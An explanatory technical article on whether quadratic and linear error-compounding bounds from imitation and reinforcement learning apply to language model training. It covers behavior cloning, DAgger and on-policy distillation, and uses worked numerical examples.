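# Do error bounds for imitation and reinforcement learning apply to language models?

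## How does generating text fit the terms of imitation and reinforcement learning?

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. To produce an answer, the program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, and often then train it further on answers it generates itself.

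Two older fields study these kinds of training. In imitation learning, a machine learns a task from an expert's demonstrations, as when a car learns to steer from recordings of a human driver. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns from a numerical reward for what it did. Imitation learning has theorems that bound how quickly a learner's errors can accumulate as a task gets longer. Some of these bounds grow linearly with the task's length and others quadratically. Reinforcement learning has its own bounds. An answer from a language model can run to thousands of tokens, so the theorems look relevant. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) notes that some researchers have taken the growth of errors to be a fundamental limit of predicting text one token at a time. Judging that claim first requires describing text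 generation in the terms the theorems use.

### An answer as a series of decisions

A model given the prompt "How many eggs are in three boxes of four?" might answer "Three boxes of four eggs hold twelve eggs." If each word and the full stop count as one token, the answer has ten tokens, including the special token that marks its end. Real systems split text a little differently.

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, which consist of states, the actions available in each state, a transition rule for which state follows an action, and a reward. For text, the state is the prompt plus all the tokens generated so far, the action is the next token, and the transition rule appends that token to the state. In the example, the state after four steps is the prompt followed by "Three boxes of four". The next action is "eggs", and the next state is the same text with "eggs" added.

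When a language model appends a token, the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state, so the only randomness is in the choice of token. A robot that turns its wheels, by contrast, may slip on the floor. Each state also contains its own history, so no state can occur twice in one answer. The model cannot delete a wrong token and can only add a correction after it. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that when a model uses tools, the state must also include what the tools return, which the model does not control.

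A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A language model is nearly a policy, but the policy also depends on the decoding method, which picks tokens using the model's probabilities. A model that always outputs its most likely token follows a different policy from the same model sampling from those probabilities. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) therefore measures error for a model and a decoding method together.

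A trajectory is one whole episode, here the prompt with its complete answer, and a rollout is a trajectory that the trained model produces by acting on its own. The horizon, H, is the number of steps, so H = 10 in the example. Real answers vary in length, and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) handles this by adding a final state that follows the end token and carries no reward. H can then be the length of the longest permitted answer, and a shorter answer stays in the final state for the remaining steps.

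The number of possible trajectories is enormous. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's report on an open model of that name, gives a vocabulary of 202,048 tokens, which allows about 10⁵³ different ten-token sequences.

The reward is a number attached to each step. In *Baselines and Score Centering*, it is zero at every step except the last, where the finished answer receives its score. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) had earlier used the same setup for text generation, with the next word as the action and a single reward at the end for overlap with a reference text. The expected reward of a policy π, written J(π), is the total reward along a trajectory, averaged over all the trajectories π might produce. Most of the theorems bound the regret, which is the expert's expected reward minus the learner's. Because regret compares averages,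 it can be small even if the learner on rare occasions produces a very bad answer.

### Why next-token training is behavior cloning

The expert is the source of the demonstrations, which for a language model means the people or other model that produced the training text. Behavior cloning is the simplest way to imitate an expert. It applies ordinary supervised learning to the expert's recorded trajectories, with each state as an input and the expert's action as the correct output, so the learner never acts during training.

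Training a language model on text does exactly this. The loss at each step is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a prompt x and a recorded answer a₁, …, a_H, the chain rule of probability gives

$$-\log \pi(a_1,\dots,a_H \mid x) \;=\; -\log \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(a_h \mid x, a_1,\dots,a_{h-1}) \;=\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} -\log \pi(a_h \mid x, a_1,\dots,a_{h-1}).$$

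The left-hand side is the negative log-likelihood of the whole answer, and the right-hand side is the behavior-cloning loss summed over its tokens, so a model that minimizes one minimizes the other. If a model gives probability 0.9 to each of the ten tokens about the eggs, it gives the whole answer probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Both sides then equal about 1.05 (in natural logarithms).

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) builds its analysis on this identity. The identity is exact and doesn't assume that tokens are independent, because any probability distribution over sequences factors into the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Next-token training therefore aims at the expert's distribution over entire trajectories, even though the model predicts only one token at a time.

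The expert doesn't have to be good at the task, either. Foster and colleagues allow it to be any policy, and regret measures only how much worse the learner does than the expert. If people get the egg question wrong a third of the time, a model that imitates them perfectly will get it wrong just as often and still have zero regret.

The identity does not determine how the model behaves on text it has generated itself. During training, every state comes from the expert, but during generation, every state after the prompt contains the model's own output. Ranzato and colleagues named this mismatch exposure bias. Suppose the model begins its answer with "Three boxes of five". If no recorded answer starts like that, training has given the model no direct guidance on what should follow, and another mistake may be more likely. This could lead to compounding error, in which total error grows faster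 than in proportion to length because early mistakes lead to states where later ones are more likely or more serious. Every model trained only on recorded text has exposure bias, but whether it causes compounding error is largely an empirical question.

### Three training signals

One remedy is online imitation learning, which trains the learner on states it reaches itself. The best-known algorithm for this is DAgger, from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). DAgger first trains a policy on expert trajectories. The policy then acts, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. DAgger adds these labeled states to the dataset for the next round of training. In the egg example, the expert would have to supply a next token after "Three boxes of five", and a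 recorded answer doesn't contain one.

Finding the best next word after an arbitrary string of model output was long impractical, and Ranzato and colleagues described it as generally intractable. But in distillation, a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model, which can assign probabilities to the next token after any text, including the student's. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a procedure in which the student generates an answer and a single pass through the teacher yields a score for every token in it. "On-policy" means trained on trajectories that the model itself generated. Each score depends on the preceding text, so a wrong token may go unpenalized if it follows predictably from earlier mistakes. In one example, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, and the teacher's scores penalize the tokens where the reasoning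 goes wrong but not the wrong final answer.

Reinforcement learning also uses the learner's own trajectories but needs no expert. The learner receives a reward and must work out which actions earn it. If the answer about the eggs scores zero, the learner cannot tell from the score whether the first mistake was "five" or "twelve".

| Training method | Who wrote the text | What the learner receives |
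|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on documents | People, mostly | The actual next token |
| Supervised fine-tuning | People or a teacher model | The actual next token |
| Distillation on recorded text | People or a teacher model | The teacher's token or its probabilities |
| On-policy distillation | The learner | The teacher's probabilities at each token |
| Reinforcement learning | The learner | A reward, often one number per answer |

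The top three rows are all behavior cloning, on-policy distillation is online imitation learning, and the last row is neither. The contrast between quadratic and linear bounds is between behavior cloning and online imitation learning, though people sometimes cite it as if it were between imitation and reinforcement learning.

Current models combine all of these methods. *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes a student model trained to imitate a larger one, Muse Spark. For the first 95% of pretraining, the student learned to match Muse Spark's probabilities on web documents, code and other recorded material. For the last 5%, it learned to predict the actual next tokens. It then went through supervised fine-tuning, followed by on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning with reward models (models that score answers) and automatic verifiers.

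Two of these stages are easy to misclassify. Pretraining used a teacher, but on text the student had not written, so it was behavior cloning with more informative labels. The fine-tuning data included Muse Spark's own trajectories, but the developers kept only those whose reward exceeded a threshold. The expert in that case is Muse Spark with its low-scoring attempts removed, which is a different and presumably better policy than Muse Spark itself.

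### Measuring the gap between learner and expert

To say how close a learner has come to its expert, the theorems use distances between probability distributions. Three of them recur. For distributions P and Q over outcomes z, they are the total variation distance, the squared Hellinger distance and the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z |P(z)-Q(z)|$$

$$D_{\mathrm{H}}^2(P,Q)=\sum_z \left(\sqrt{P(z)}-\sqrt{Q(z)}\right)^2$$

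$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_z P(z)\log\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event, and ranges from 0 to 1. Squared Hellinger distance ranges from 0 to 2 in this convention (some textbooks halve it). KL divergence is the average, under P, of the log ratio of P's probability to Q's, and has no upper limit.

In this example, the expert is a fair coin and the learner is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The table gives the distances between them for a single flip and for a trajectory of ten independent flips.

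| Distance | One flip | Ten flips |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.21 | 1.34 |
| KL, expert to learner | 0.51 | 5.11 |
| KL, learner to expert | 0.37 | 3.68 |

Total variation distance can be interpreted as lost reward. If tails earns a reward of 1 and heads earns 0, the expert averages 0.5 and the learner 0.1, and the shortfall of 0.4 is the total variation distance. For ten flips, if the reward is 1 whenever seven or fewer come up heads, the expert averages about 0.95 and the learner 0.07, a shortfall of 0.88. Rohatgi and colleagues state the general rule that when states record their own history, as they do in text, the total variation distance between the learner's trajectories and the expert's equals the largest possible shortfall in expected reward under any scoring of trajectories from 0 to 1.

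With unlimited data, the average log loss equals the KL divergence from expert to learner plus a constant that depends only on the expert, so minimizing one minimizes the other. This divergence becomes infinite if the learner gives probability zero to something the expert sometimes does. For on-policy distillation, Thinking Machines uses the reverse KL divergence, from student to teacher, which is large when the student does things the teacher rarely would.

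Squared Hellinger distance is less familiar, but recent theory relies heavily on it. It stays finite even when KL is infinite, and is 0.59 for the coin with two heads. Foster and colleagues show that log-loss training controls it directly when the model class contains the expert. It is at least the square of the total variation distance and at most twice that distance.

### How much reward there is to lose

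The reward range, R, is the largest total reward possible in one trajectory. Foster and colleagues distinguish two cases. With dense reward, each step can earn between 0 and 1, so R can be as large as H. An editor who awards a point for each acceptable token, including the full stop and the end token, can award up to ten points for the egg answer and up to a thousand for a thousand-token answer. With one pass-or-fail score at the end, such as a point for answering twelve, R = 1 at any length.

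The choice between pass-or-fail and dense reward can change how a bound looks without any change in the model. For example, an expert might always earn the maximum reward, while a learner does so in 19 rollouts out of 20 but goes wrong at the first token of the other and earns nothing for it. Under pass-or-fail scoring, the learner's regret is 0.05 whether the answer is ten tokens long or a thousand. Under dense reward, with up to one point per token, it is 0.5 for ten tokens and 50 for a thousand. The regret grows because longer answers have a higher maximum reward, even though the learner fails no more often on them.

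Under dense reward, a regret bound is meaningful only relative to the total available reward, which grows in proportion to the length H. Regret proportional to H is a constant share of that total, while regret proportional to H² is a share that grows with H until all of the reward is lost.

R depends on the range of the total reward, not on when the reward arrives. A reward of 1/H at every step gives R = 1, and so does a single reward of 1 at the end. Thinking Machines uses "dense" in a different sense, to describe how often the learner receives feedback, and calls supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation dense and reinforcement learning sparse. If a model gets feedback on every token but its users care only about the final answer, training is dense in that sense and R is still 1.

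Many uses of language models fit R = 1, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known solution or writing a program that must pass its tests. Others fall in between. An agent that works through fifty separate errands, with a point for each, has R = 50 whether it uses a hundred tokens per errand or ten thousand.

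## Where do the quadratic and linear bounds come from?

The quadratic bound comes from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), which trained programs to steer a racing kart and play Mario Bros. by imitating an expert. The paper worked out how much reward a program with a small error rate in training could lose during play. Its theorem assumes dense reward, with up to one point available in each of H steps, and an expert that always takes the same action in the same state. The error rate, ε, is the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits.

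### From a small error rate to H²ε

Suppose first that ε is the same at every step, and that the learner and expert start in the same state. As long as the learner picks the expert's actions, it stays in states the expert would visit, where its chance of a mistake is ε per step. So the chance of at least one mistake by step t is at most tε.

After its first mistake, the learner may reach states the expert never visits, and ε puts no limit on how badly it acts there. The proof assumes the worst, which is that the learner loses the full point at that step and at every later one. The expected loss at step t is then at most tε, and adding up the steps gives

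$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{H} t\,\varepsilon\;=\;\frac{H(H+1)}{2}\,\varepsilon\;\le\;H^2\varepsilon,$$

where π* is the expert and π the learner.

The sum is only about half of H²ε, but the full H²ε is needed when mistakes are unevenly spread. A learner with an average error rate of ε could make all its mistakes at the first step, where it would err with probability Hε and lose H points each time. Ross and colleagues describe an example from the 2010 paper in which the loss is exactly H²ε if the expert loses nothing.

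The quadratic bound has one factor of H because the learner has H chances to make a first mistake, and another because it can lose up to H points afterwards. With a single pass-or-fail score, it can lose only one point, so the same argument gives a bound of Hε.

People don't always choose the same next word after the same text, so an expert that always takes the same action in a given state is a poor model of them. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, proved the same bound for experts whose action in a given state can vary. Their ε is the total variation distance between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities, averaged over the states the expert visits.

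### When one mistake loses everything

A simple task shows that losses can really grow this fast. The expert's action earns one point at each step. Any other action leads to a state that offers no reward and has no way out. A learner that errs with probability ε at each step makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and loses the H − t + 1 points from that step onward. Its expected loss is

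$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}(H-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}.$$

With ε = 0.00001 and H = 1,000, the learner completes the task without a mistake about 99% of the time, but its expected loss is about 5 points. If each mistake lost only the point for its own step, the expected loss would be 0.01 points. Doubling the task to 2,000 steps raises the expected loss to about 20 points, which is 1% of the available reward instead of 0.5%.

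The table compares the two kinds of task with the bound for H = 1,000, where a learner can lose at most 1,000 points.

| Error rate ε | Loss if a mistake costs one point | Loss if a mistake costs all later points | Bound H²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 48 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

The bound is useful only when ε is below 1/H. For a thousand-token answer, that means less than one disagreement per thousand tokens, because at ε = 0.001 the bound equals the maximum possible loss.

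Errors can also compound without such a trap. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The formula for its errors fits a sequence that should alternate between 0 and 1. After one slip, every later item is wrong until a second slip puts the output back in step. With ε = 0.00001 and 1,000 items, the expected number of wrong items is again about 5.

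In many tasks, the effects of a mistake fade. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) therefore recommends treating H as an effective horizon, which depends on how long one mistake can propagate and may be much shorter than the episode. If a mistake in the 1,000-step task spoiled only the next 20 steps, the expected loss would be about 0.2 points instead of 5.

### Why training on the learner's own states helps

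The quadratic bound allows for the worst case in unfamiliar states because ε measures the learner's error rate only on the expert's states. We can get a better bound if we know ε′, the learner's error rate on the states it reaches itself.

The proof compares policies that differ at a single step. In each policy, the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest, so the expert acts throughout when t = 0 and the learner does when t = H. Increasing t by one changes who chooses one action, in a state that the learner reached. This makes no difference if the learner picks the expert's action, and otherwise loses at most μ, the recoverability constant, defined as the most total reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards.

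In symbols, let Q_t(s, a) be the expected reward from step t onward if action a is taken in state s and the expert acts from then on. The total regret is the sum of these one-step changes:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\big[Q_t(s_t,\pi^*(s_t))-Q_t(s_t,\pi(s_t))\big]\;\le\;\mu H\varepsilon'.$$

Ross and colleagues proved this for any policy, however it was trained. The usual statement that online imitation gives a loss of order μHε uses the same letter for both error rates, but a learner trained by behavior cloning can have a tiny ε and a large ε′.

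μ depends on the task. In the alternating sequence it is 1, because an expert who knows the position in the sequence can write the correct symbol right after a mistake. With H = 1,000 and ε′ = 0.00001, the loss is then at most 0.01. In the task where one mistake loses everything, even the expert cannot recover, so μ = H = 1,000. The bound is then 10, the same as the quadratic bound for an equal error rate, so online imitation has no advantage.

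### How DAgger finds such a policy

A developer still needs a way to make ε′ small. If H is short, one option is to train a separate policy for each step. The policy for step 1 is trained on the expert's demonstrations. The learner then takes step 1 itself and the expert takes over, which provides training data for the step 2 policy, and so on. Each policy is trained on the kind of states it will act on in use, but a thousand-step task would need a thousand policies.

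DAgger instead trains one policy for all steps, retraining it each round on all the states the expert has labeled so far. The learner trains on the expert's answers but does not carry them out. After N rounds, the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

Proving that DAgger works is difficult because each new policy may reach states that no earlier policy did, so a low error rate on the old data doesn't guarantee a low one when the new policy is used. Ross and colleagues solved this with a result from online learning, which studies algorithms that choose a policy in each round and receive its loss only afterwards.

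In that field, "regret" instead means the average loss of the policies the algorithm chose, minus the average loss of the single policy that would have done best over the same rounds. An algorithm is called "no-regret" if this difference shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

In DAgger, the loss in each round is the current policy's error rate on the states it has just visited, which is ε′ for that policy. Let ε_N be the average error rate of the best single policy over the states from all N rounds. If the training method has no regret, the average ε′ across the rounds is at most ε_N plus a term that goes to zero as N grows. At least one of the policies does as well as the average, so its loss relative to the expert is at most about μHε_N.

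According to Bagnell, if training finds no policy with a low error rate on the combined data, the learning problem has become too hard. Otherwise, one of the policies from the N rounds performs well on the states it reaches itself. The linear bound therefore depends on whether the model class contains a policy that can imitate the expert on both the expert's states and those the learner reaches.

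The proof of DAgger's guarantee also assumes a strongly convex loss, meaning roughly that the loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this condition, though Bagnell reports that the approach often works well where it fails. With a fixed number of trajectories per round, the theorem also requires on the order of μ²H² rounds, or about a million for μ = 1 and H = 1,000.

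In practice, Ross and colleagues needed far fewer. They trained a program to steer a kart on a track floating in space, using about 1,000 labeled images per round. Behavior cloning did not improve with more data, because the expert's laps were all similar and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track. In Mario Bros., the behavior-cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and never showed how to get free. Policies trained on the states they reached themselves eventually learned to get free.

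These experiments support the explanation behind the theorem, but they did not vary task length, so they could not test whether losses grow with H or H².

### Can any algorithm avoid the quadratic growth?

The results so far don't show that behavior cloning must have quadratic loss. H²ε is an upper bound, so the actual loss may be much smaller. The examples show only that some policy with error rate ε loses that much, and behavior cloning might not produce such a policy. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in the example from Ross and Bagnell's paper, behavior cloning matches the expert perfectly after training on a single trajectory.

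To show that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable, one has to start from the amount of data instead of an assumed error rate. Rajaraman and colleagues considered tasks with a limited number of states, |S|, in which the expert may follow a different rule at each step. Seeing what it does in some state at step 5 therefore gives no information about what it would do there at step 6. They proved that for any learning algorithm with N episodes of data, some task exists on which its expected regret is at least of order

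$$\min\left\{H,\;\frac{|S|H^2}{N}\right\}.$$

The proof uses a version of the task in which one mistake loses all remaining reward. If the learner takes the expert's action, it moves to a new state drawn at random. Most states have a probability of about 1/N of being drawn at a given step, so each of these has roughly a 37% chance of never appearing at that step in N trajectories. When the learner meets a state it has not seen at that step, it has to guess. This forces an error rate of order |S|/N, and the factor of H² follows from the earlier argument. With 100 states and 10 million trajectories, |S|/N is 0.00001, the error rate in the example above.

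Letting the learner question the expert during its own episodes does not help here. If the learner departs from the expert's action, it enters the state with no exit and learns nothing more that is useful in that episode. It learns most by following the expert throughout, which yields the same data as a recorded demonstration. Behavior cloning achieves a regret of order |S|H²/N for an expert with fixed actions, so no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor across all such tasks.

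*On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, by Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, shows that when μ is small, a learner that can query the expert achieves a regret of order μ|S|H/N. It also proves that any algorithm using only recorded demonstrations still has a regret of order |S|H²/N on some task with μ as low as 1, where the learner could recover from mistakes but the demonstrations don't show it how.

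That paper also shows that recordings can be enough for linear growth. If the expert chooses actions by a linear rule with the same d parameters at every step, a learner can achieve regret of order dH/N, up to logarithmic factors, without any interaction. This is because what it learns at one step carries over to the others. A language model also uses the same parameters for every token, so the worst case for step-dependent experts may have little relevance to it. The choice of training loss also matters.

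The results therefore support different conclusions:

| Result | Size of regret | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate ε on the expert's states | At most H²ε | Upper bound for every policy with that error rate |
| One mistake loses everything | About H²ε/2 when ε is well below 1/H | Lower bound for one policy on one task |
| DAgger | At most about μHε | Upper bound for one algorithm, if training has no regret |
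| Step-dependent expert, with or without questions | At least of order \|S\|H²/N | Lower bound for every algorithm, each on its worst task |
| Small μ, recordings only | At least of order \|S\|H²/N | Lower bound for every algorithm without interaction, each on its worst task |

None of these is a lower bound that holds for every task, which would be needed to prove that a model trained on recorded text must fail on long answers.

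The comparison also depends on how one measures the expert's work. The lower bounds are in terms of episodes, regardless of how many states the expert labels in each. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, instead count individual labels. In their version of DAgger, the expert labels one state per rollout, and the regret is at most about μH log(B)/N, where N is now the number of labels and B is the number of policies in the class. If labeling a state takes C times as much effort as recording one step of a demonstration, their guarantee is better than the one for behavior cloning when C is well below R/μ. On several of the simulated robot tasks they tested, which had 1,000 steps, their method matched or beat behavior cloning while using half as many labels.

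For a question with a pass-or-fail score, R is 1, so the guarantee is better for online imitation only if the expert can largely recover from any mistake. The expert cannot recover from ending the answer too early, because nothing can be added after the end token. If stopping early turns a sure pass into a fail, μ is also 1, and the theorem gives online imitation no advantage.

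## Does the quadratic penalty survive the loss that language models are trained with?

The H²ε bound takes the learner's error rate per step as given, however the learner was trained. Foster and colleagues instead ask how much reward a learner can lose if it minimizes log loss on n complete expert trajectories, as a language model does. If the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, the quadratic growth disappears, provided the learner uses the same parameters at every step. If the expert's choices vary, as a human writer's do, the amount of reward the learner can lose depends on the scoring rule.

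In the basic setting, the learner chooses from a finite set Π of candidate policies. This set is assumed to include the expert's policy, an assumption called realizability. The more candidates there are, the more data the learner needs to rule out the wrong ones.

### From log loss to whole trajectories

The candidate with the lowest log loss gives the n recorded trajectories the highest probability. A wrong candidate can have the lowest loss only if it gives them at least as much probability as the expert's policy does.

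Suppose a candidate's distribution over trajectories is at squared Hellinger distance D² from the expert's. For one recorded trajectory, take the candidate's probability divided by the expert's. The square root of this ratio averages 1 − D²/2. The recordings are independent, so for all n together the average is (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). By Markov's inequality, this also limits the chance that the candidate matches or beats the expert's policy. Adding up the chances for all |Π| candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's choice π satisfies

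$$D_{\mathrm{H}}^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}\big)\;\le\;\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where ℙ^π is the distribution of trajectories when π acts. With a million candidates, 10,000 recordings and δ = 0.01, the distance is at most 0.0037. H does not appear because the argument treats each trajectory as a single observation, however many steps it has.

KL divergence doesn't have this property. Suppose one trajectory in n is of a rare kind, and the learner gives every token in these trajectories half the probability it should. These trajectories add about 0.7H/n to the KL divergence but at most 2/n to the squared Hellinger distance. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a class of models with a single parameter. For any method the learner uses to pick a model, the class contains an expert for which the KL divergence is at least H/(4n) with probability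 at least a quarter. In the paper's experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence after training grew linearly with length. A model's excess log loss on whole answers can therefore grow with length even when the Hellinger guarantee does not weaken.

### Counting trajectories with any disagreement

For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\;\le\;4R\cdot D_{\mathrm{H}}^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}\big).$$

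The proof counts errors differently. Suppose the expert acts for a whole trajectory, and at each state we also draw the action that the learner would have taken. Let ρ be the probability that the two actions differ at least once. The regret is at most Rρ, because the learner earns the same reward as the expert on trajectories where they never differ, and loses at most R on each of the others.

This definition of ρ uses the states the expert visits. The learner could act instead, with the expert naming its own choice at each state. This change matters a lot for error rates per step. In the 1,000-step task where one mistake loses everything, a learner might err with probability 0.00001 per step on the expert's states. If it also errs at every step after its first mistake, its error rate on its own states is about 0.005, or 500 times as high. But ρ is about 1% whether the expert or the learner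 acts.

The probability that the expert produces a given trajectory and the learner agrees throughout is the product of the environment's transition probabilities, the expert's probability for each action and the learner's probability for each action. The product is the same if the learner produces the trajectory and the expert agrees throughout. Summing over all trajectories therefore gives the same probability of complete agreement, and so the same ρ. The learner and the expert are in identical states until they first disagree, and after that the trajectory already counts as a failure, so nothing the learner does in unfamiliar states can make it count again.

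The last step shows that ρ is at most 4D². This is easy to check for text, where a deterministic expert has one answer to each prompt. If the learner gives that answer probability p, the chance of any disagreement is 1 − p, and the squared Hellinger distance is always at least as large, at 2 − 2√p. For the ten-token answer about eggs, with probability 0.9 per token, the chance of disagreement is 0.65 and the squared Hellinger distance is 0.82.

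Combining the two inequalities gives a regret of at most about 8R log(|Π|/δ)/n, which is 0.015R with the numbers above. On a pass-or-fail task, the learner's success rate is then at most 1.5 percentage points below the expert's, whether answers have ten tokens or ten thousand. With dense reward over 1,000 steps, the learner loses at most 15 points out of 1,000. The older analysis gives a bound of order RH log(|Π|/δ)/n, which here is more than 1,800 points and is useless because the learner can't lose more than 1,000.

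### Where the extra factor of H went

Each mistake loses as much reward as before. In the task where one mistake loses everything, a learner with a fixed error rate ε has a ρ of about Hε, so Rρ is about H²ε. But n recordings limit ρ, not just ε. A candidate that errs with probability ε per step will disagree with the expert somewhere in a recording with probability about Hε, so longer recordings are more likely to rule it out. The candidates that remain after n recordings have a ρ of order log|Π|/n. If their mistakes are evenly spread, their error rate per step is only about log|Π|/(nH).

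The older analysis combined two worst cases that cannot occur together. A surviving candidate can have an error rate per step of log|Π|/n at any length, but only if its mistakes are bunched into a few trajectories, for example because it gets every token wrong on a rare kind of prompt. For each mistake to lose H points, the mistakes must fall in different trajectories. When they are bunched, the first one in a trajectory may lose all H points, leaving none for the later ones to lose.

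This result helps only if log|Π| stays the same as H grows. That is plausible when the learner applies one set of parameters at every step, as a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) does. If the learner instead chooses a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows in proportion to H. With two options per step, there are 2¹⁰ policies for ten steps and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for a thousand, so log|Π| rises from about 7 to 693. The bound then has an extra factor of H and is quadratic again under dense reward. The result is therefore consistent with the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, which allows experts to follow a different rule at every step.

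For models with continuous parameters, the bound uses a count of meaningfully different policies instead of |Π|. In a simple class with d parameters, where a softmax turns weighted features into probabilities, log|Π| becomes roughly d log(Hn), so the bound depends on H only logarithmically.

Foster and colleagues show that minimizing the number of wrong actions gives the same kind of bound if every candidate is deterministic and the learner matches every recorded action, so log loss is not solely responsible for the improvement. Log loss is more practical because it also works for experts whose choices vary, and its guarantee weakens gradually when training stops short of the minimum. An excess log loss of ε_opt per trajectory adds a term of order Rε_opt to the bound. However, developers usually report loss per token, and an excess of 0.001 per token adds up to 1 over a thousand-token answer,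 which is enough to make the bound useless. If training leaves a fixed excess per token, the bound again includes a factor of H.

### Can online imitation do better?

Foster and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound for every policy class, even if it can question the expert during its own episodes. Their example has two states, two actions and two candidate policies. Each episode stays in the state where it starts. The candidates differ only in the rarer state, which comes up once in 56n episodes. Each correct action in that state earns a point.

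In n episodes, the learner has less than a 2% chance of seeing the rare state. If it never sees the state, it has to guess which candidate is the expert, and a wrong guess loses all H points whenever the state comes up later. The expected regret is therefore at least of order H/n. In text, the rare state corresponds to a prompt format that appears once in 560,000 prompts, when the learner has trained on 10,000. Questioning the expert about the learner's own answers doesn't help, because the learner doesn't choose the prompts. Recoverability doesn't help either, since μ is only 1 in this example.

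Online imitation can still be better for particular policy classes. If each step has its own policy, a log-loss version of DAgger has regret of order μ log|Π|/n, with μ in place of R. With shared parameters, its guarantee is of order μH log|Π|/n, which is better than behavior cloning's only if μ is below R/H. For a thousand-token answer with a pass-or-fail score, this means that no single wrong token could lower the expert's chance of passing by more than a tenth of a percentage point. These comparisons are based on the number of trajectories, whereas the advantage that Li and Zhang found for online imitation came from counting individual labels. Foster and colleagues also give examples in which interaction helps for reasons unrelated to length.

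### When the expert's choices vary

People continue the same text in different ways, and teacher models usually sample their answers. For such experts, ρ is no longer a useful measure of error. If the expert flips ten fair coins, a perfect copy will match all ten flips with probability 1/1,024. But the squared Hellinger distance between the expert and a perfect copy is still zero, and the log-loss guarantee holds for any expert in Π.

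A simple argument now bounds the regret. It is at most R times the total variation distance, which is at most the square root of the squared Hellinger distance. So

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\;\le\;R\,\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With a million candidates and 10,000 recordings, this bound allows a pass-or-fail success rate up to 6.1 percentage points below the expert's, compared with 1.5 for a deterministic expert. The bound still doesn't contain H when R = 1, but making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many recordings, compared with ten times as many for a deterministic expert.

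The slower rate comes from having to estimate frequencies. If an expert chooses between two methods for solving a problem, and only one of them works, the learner has to estimate how often the expert uses each. With n examples, the estimate is typically off by about 1/√n, so the learner's success rate differs from the expert's by a similar amount.

Foster and colleagues prove a sharper bound that replaces R in the main term with σ, which measures how much the expert's choices affect its reward. For text, σ² is the variance of the expert's score on a given prompt, averaged over prompts. With pass-or-fail scoring, σ² is at most 0.25, and it is 0.22 if people answer the egg question correctly two times in three. If they always answer correctly, σ² is zero no matter how much their wording varies. The regret then shrinks at nearly the same 1/n rate as for a deterministic expert.

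For text, the σ/√n rate is also close to the best possible. Given any expert and scoring rule, if the number of recordings is large enough, there is a second expert so similar that no method can reliably tell the two apart from that many recordings. Any method therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of scoring worse than one of them by order σ/√n, under either the original scoring rule or its reverse.

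### What remains quadratic under dense reward

With dense reward, R = H and the bound for a stochastic expert becomes H√(log|Π|/n). To keep the lost reward below a fixed amount, the learner needs on the order of H² trajectories. Foster and colleagues show that this scaling is unavoidable in the worst case, even when there are only two candidate policies and the learner can query the expert.

In the most extreme version of the example, only the expert's first choice matters. There are two candidate experts, one that picks option A slightly more than half the time and one that picks it slightly less. The choice determines whether every later step earns a point, but the learner never sees the rewards and doesn't know which option they favor, so it has to match the expert's frequency. If the candidates' frequencies differ by Δ, telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² trajectories, and choosing the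 wrong one can lose about ΔH points. To bring the loss down to one point, the learner must detect a Δ of about 1/H, which takes about H² trajectories. Questioning the expert doesn't help, because each answer is another random draw from the same distribution.

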